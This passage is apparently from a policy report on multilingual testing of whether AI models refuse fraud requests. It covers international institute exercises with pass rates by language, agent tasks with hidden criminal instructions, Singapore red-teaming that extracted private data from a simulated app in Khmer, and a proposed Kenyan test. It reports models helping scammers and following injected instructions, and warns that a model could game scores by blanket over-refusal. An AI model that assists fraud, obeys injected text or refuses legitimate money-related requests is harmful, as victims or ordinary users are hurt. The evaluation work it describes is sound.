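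Giving every language the same number of prompts helps only a little. If six languages score 98% and a seventh scores 80%, the pooled score is 95.4%. Pooling across policy areas hides a weak result further. If 16 policy areas, including fraud, and seven languages had equal shares, one prompt in 112 would be a fraud request in Hindi. The model could comply with all of these requests, and its overall score would fall by less than a point.

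When Anthropic tested the models alone, Claude Fable 5.1's pooled score was almost two points below Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had to break the scores down to find that most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Publishing fraud results for each language would let outsiders run the same kind of check. With 100 prompts per language, a refusal rate of 95% would have a margin of error of about four points, small enough to reveal an 18-point gap.

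### What the joint tests found

A group of government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published results by language. The network brings together AI safety institutes and similar offices, and its members include Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the network's first exercise, which measured ability rather than safety. The second exercise tested refusals in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models, Mistral Large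 and Gemma 2. People fluent in each language then graded the answers.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so a developer can't assume another company's results apply to its own model. The exercise had no separate score for fraud. Its nearest category was non-violent crime, with 100 prompts on offences such as money laundering and tax evasion.

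The third exercise tested fraud directly. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, simulated tasks in nine languages. Of the 156 tasks in each language, 77 concerned fraud. In most of these, the user asked for something criminal, and the model passed only if it refused outright. In the others, an innocent task contained a hidden instruction from a criminal, and the model passed if it did the task without obeying the instruction.

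Model A was a large commercial model, and Model B was a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The table shows the share of fraud tasks that each handled safely, according to human graders. The English and Japanese figures combine the results Japan's institute published for the two kinds of task.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 39% |
| Swahili | 49% | 16% |
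| Japanese | 48% | 30% |
| Hindi | 44% | 27% |
| Korean | 34% | 22% |

Each figure is based on 77 tasks and has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so most gaps between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Different people graded each language, and the institutes ran each test only once. Translation errors also made some of the simulated tools fail. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between English and Korean for Model A or the 23-point gap between English and Swahili for Model B.

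Model A's combined scores in Swahili (49%) and English (53%) are close only because they pool two kinds of task. When the user openly asked for help with fraud, as a scammer would, Model A refused 37 of 64 tasks in English (58%) and 25 of 64 in Swahili (39%). In the 13 tasks with a hidden instruction, it passed 4 in English and all 13 in Swahili. Seah and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated hidden instructions as ordinary text, so the perfect score in Swahili may reflect a failure to understand the trap. Stricter grading in Japan, which supplied the English figures used here, is another possible reason for the difference.

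The institutes also had two AI models judge every task, and their results differed from those of human graders. One AI judge found that Model A refused 75% of openly criminal requests in English and 63% in Japanese, while human graders put the rates at 58% and 53%. The AI judge therefore made the model look safer in both languages and more than doubled the gap between them. Averaged across languages, the two AI judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. On fraud tasks in Swahili, they disagreed with people on 30% and 38%.

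These pass rates are for models tested in about 2025, and newer ones are harder to trick. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in its own tests, up from 96.23%. The joint exercise also provides little evidence about local fraud, because nearly all of its tasks came from public benchmarks written in English. One task involved a fake application for an American Social Security number. A Swahili version of such a task tests how well the model understands the language, but not how it responds to a Kenyan scam. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, about an eighth of the total.

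### Singapore's regional exercises

Singapore has recruited people across Asia to attack AI systems in their own languages, a form of testing called red teaming. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran the first exercise in late 2024. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages.

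Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the incidents took only one prompt. The 70% in the headline depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it doesn't show that the models were weaker in regional ones. If participants made 70% of their attempts in regional languages, the models failed at the same rate in regional languages as in others.

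The organisers' preparation is a better guide for fraud testing than their results. Before the exercise, participants from each country chose their three main concerns about bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* also recommends consulting people in each country on what counts as harmful. A fraud test could likewise ask people in each country which types of scam concern them most.

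The second exercise tested for leaks of private data instead of bias, and used simulated apps instead of bare models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries attempted seven challenges. One participant needed 1.09 hours to extract protected data from an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. This is a single comparison, and practice may explain part of the difference if the participant tried English first. Neither exercise tested fraud or recruited people in Africa or Latin America.

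### A test for one country

A test for Kenya or Brazil should start from how scams work there. The table lists possible starting choices, which designers should replace with whatever a survey of local victims shows to be common.

| | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system | M-Pesa mobile money | Pix |
| Contact channel | Text messages and phone calls | WhatsApp and phone calls |
| Impersonated institutions | Mobile-money operator, bank, tax authority | Bank, online shop, benefits office |
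| Scam types | False payment notices, fees for fake jobs, fake loans | Calls from a fake bank, a "relative" with a new number, fake sales |
| Languages | Swahili, English and a mixture of the two | Brazilian Portuguese |

In Kenya, for example, the organisers would write short briefs, each naming a scam type, an impersonated institution and the help the scammer wants. Kenyan writers would turn each brief into three equally serious requests, one in Swahili, one in English and one that mixes the two, as many people do when they text. None would be a translation of another. The writers could work from real scam messages, as Taylor and Robert did in Malawi.

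A translated test prompt can be pointless in another country. In the second joint exercise, Canadian graders dealt with a prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem. It was meant to test whether models respect copyright, but the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada. A translated request for a fake American cheque would also be a poor test in a country where people pay by phone.

The test needs enough requests to show differences between languages. With 400 harmful requests in each of the three forms, a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Single requests would not cover scams that build trust slowly, so the organisers should add simulated conversations like Anthropic's, using many different scenarios rather than many runs of a few.

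#### What graders would score

Two Kenyan graders would read each response, and a third would settle disagreements. The graders would record whether the model complied and, separately, whether its answer would fool a Kenyan. Vij and colleagues found more meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in better-resourced languages. A model that agrees to write a scam message but produces broken Swahili has failed to refuse but has given the scammer little help. The most informative figure is therefore the share of requests that got usable help.

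A developer could reach a perfect refusal rate by making its model refuse everything about money in Swahili. To catch this, the test should include perhaps 200 legitimate requests in each form. These could ask for a shopkeeper's polite payment reminder, a bank's warning to customers, or a parent's message asking relatives for help with school fees. If the model refused none of the 200, its true over-refusal rate would almost certainly be below 2%.

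Some of the legitimate requests should come from people asking whether a message they received is a scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to check for scams more often than scammers use it to commit fraud. A model that recognises a fake American tax demand but not a fake M-Pesa notice gives Kenyans less protection, even if it refuses every criminal. The *Fraud-R1* benchmark couldn't reveal that gap, because it covers only English and Chinese.

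#### Weighting by what victims can afford

Scams differ in how much they hurt, so the organisers should also publish a score that weights each type of scam by the harm it does:

**weight = victims per 1,000 adults × average loss ÷ victim's monthly income**

Each scam's loss has to be divided by the income of its typical victim, because dividing every loss by the same national average would leave the scams' relative weights unchanged. Here is an invented example with two scams.

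| | Fake payment notice | Fake investment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 1,000 adults | 60 | 5 |
| Average loss | $20 | $900 |
| Victim's monthly income | $100 | $1,500 |
| Loss as a share of monthly income | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Weight** | **12** | **3** |
| Requests that got usable help | 30% | 2% |

The weighted score is (12 × 30% + 3 × 2%) ÷ 15, so the model gave usable help with about 24% of the harm. Weighting by dollars lost would have counted the investment scam nearly four times as much as the payment notice and given a score of about 8%. A developer that tried to lower that score would concentrate on scams against better-off people.

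The weights would be only as reliable as the survey behind them. GASA's average losses for Kenya, for example, were too unstable to use. The organisers should also publish the unweighted rate for each scam and language, so that anyone can apply better weights later.

### Cost and graders

Developers may object that they can't afford a separate test for every country. The Kenyan test would cost $12,600 for the first model and $3,600 for each later one, assuming writers and graders are paid $20 an hour. It has 600 requests in each of three forms, or 1,800 in total. Writing them would take 450 hours if each took 15 minutes. Grading would take 180 hours per model if two graders each spent three minutes on every response.

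On the same assumptions, a developer could test its first model in 50 countries for $630,000 and each new model for $180,000. Management, security and the simulated conversations would raise these costs, perhaps several times over. A company that trains the most capable models could still afford the tests, but the cost would be a real barrier for a small institute. Governments could reduce it by sharing the work, as the institutes did when they translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools for the third joint exercise.

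Qualified graders are harder to find than funding. Vij and colleagues report that most languages in their exercise had few reviewers and little cross-checking. The turnout in Singapore suggests organisers can recruit willing people, but those volunteers were attacking models rather than grading hundreds of answers consistently.

AI judges could save graders' time on tests where their grades closely match human grades, but not on others. Suppose a judge grades all 400 responses in one language, and people grade a random 100 of them. The organisers can then correct the judge's score by the average difference on those 100. If the two sets of grades differ on 5% of responses, the corrected refusal rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with about 10 for the 100 human grades alone. If they differ on 30%, the margin is about 11 points, so using the judge doesn't improve the estimate.

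Disagreement between the automated judge and human graders was 30% or more for the agents' fraud tasks in Swahili. In the second exercise, where models only answered questions, it was no more than 5% in Swahili but 18.9% in Japanese. An automated judge might therefore grade many of the single requests in Kenya, but people would still have to grade the agents' tasks. The organisers would have to measure disagreement separately for each language, because it doesn't depend simply on how much data is available in that language.

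### Whether publishing results would help scammers

A published collection of requests that models failed to refuse would help criminals. It would also let a developer train its model on those requests, which would raise the model's score without making it safer in general. The joint exercise on refusals published its prompts online, which helps other researchers repeat the test but increases both risks.

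The organisers can avoid most of this by publishing the rates, the number of requests and the scam categories while keeping the requests private. Outside researchers could inspect the requests under an agreement. OpenAI takes a similar precaution when it tests a model on adversarial prompts. An attacker model that was not used in training writes half of the prompts, so the company can check whether the tested model has learned to handle attacks it did not see in training.

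Published refusal rates could still show scammers where a model is weak. If one company's model refuses far less in Swahili, for example, a gang could switch to it. The organisers could give developers the results a few months before publication so they can fix the problem, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Keeping the rates secret would protect users very little anyway, since a scammer can discover a model's weakness by asking it for help. The group that OpenAI caught writing fake job offers in Swahili found out without a published table that ChatGPT would help.

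### Whether refusals matter when open models exist

A scammer can run an open-weight model without a company monitoring its use, and some of these models refuse less often. In the joint exercise, Model B handled fewer tasks safely than Model A in every language. Software that C4ADS found in scam compounds already lets gangs switch between AI models. Czybik and colleagues' phishing experiment at a German university showed that open models are also good enough for some scams.

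Refusals might prevent only a small share of scam losses, as a rough calculation shows. In the invented Country A, scams cost $48 per adult, and AI caused $9.60 of that. Suppose half of the scammers who use AI rely on one company's model, it refuses 80% of their requests, and a quarter of the scammers it refuses carry on without AI instead of switching to another model. Refusals would then prevent 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 10%, of the losses that AI caused. That is $0.96 per adult, or 2% of all scam losses.

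The effect of refusals depends on what share of scammers switch to another model, and no known study has measured this. There are two reasons to think the share is below 100%. The romance-baiting insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT even though free alternatives existed, which suggests that convenience or quality matters to them. Open models may also be worse substitutes in low-resource languages. Model B replied in the language of the task in only 74% of Swahili cases and about half of Telugu ones, while Model A almost always did. Refusals by the strongest commercial models could therefore matter more in Swahili than in English, at least until open models write Swahili well.

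The test could measure this directly if the organisers also ran it on the best open models. Refusals could remove, at most, the usable help that a commercial model gives beyond what a scammer could get from an open one. If that extra help were close to zero for a type of scam, developers would do better to work on detecting scammers' accounts than on training the model to refuse.

### Testing the product and the payment system

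Most people use a model through a product, which can behave very differently from the model alone. Claude Fable 5.1 gave some harmful help on 5.33% of harmful requests when tested alone and on 0.47% when tested on claude.ai. Anthropic ran both tests without the live monitoring it applies to real users, so the product's actual failure rate may be lower. But a scammer who pays for direct access to the model can leave out the product's standing instructions. Developers should therefore report results by language both with and without those instructions.

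Refusal tests also don't measure what happens after a model helps a scammer. The company that runs the model may detect a scam operation from its pattern of use and close the account. With the company's agreement, researchers could run the same simulated scam operation from two accounts, one in Swahili and one in English, and count the days until the company detected each. If detection is slower in Swahili, that gap could matter more than a difference in refusals, because an account that stays open can produce thousands of messages.

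The same method would work on payments. Researchers could agree with M-Pesa's operator and the regulator to send staged scam payments between test accounts. They would record whether the operator warned the sender or held the payment, then report the scam and measure how long the operator took to freeze the receiving account. That time is one measure of enforcement capacity that few countries publish, and it would also apply to scams that used no AI.

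Scammers can switch AI models in minutes, but the money usually has to leave the victim's own account, so payment controls are harder to avoid. Domestic scam payments fell after Britain's refund rule began, although some of the fraud may have moved abroad. No comparable estimate exists for the effect of AI models refusing to help scammers. A country with money for only one test would probably learn more about its losses by simulating scam payments than by testing whether models refuse. Developers should still pay for refusal tests, because they control their models, and Kenya's regulators can't fix a model that helps scammers in Swahili.
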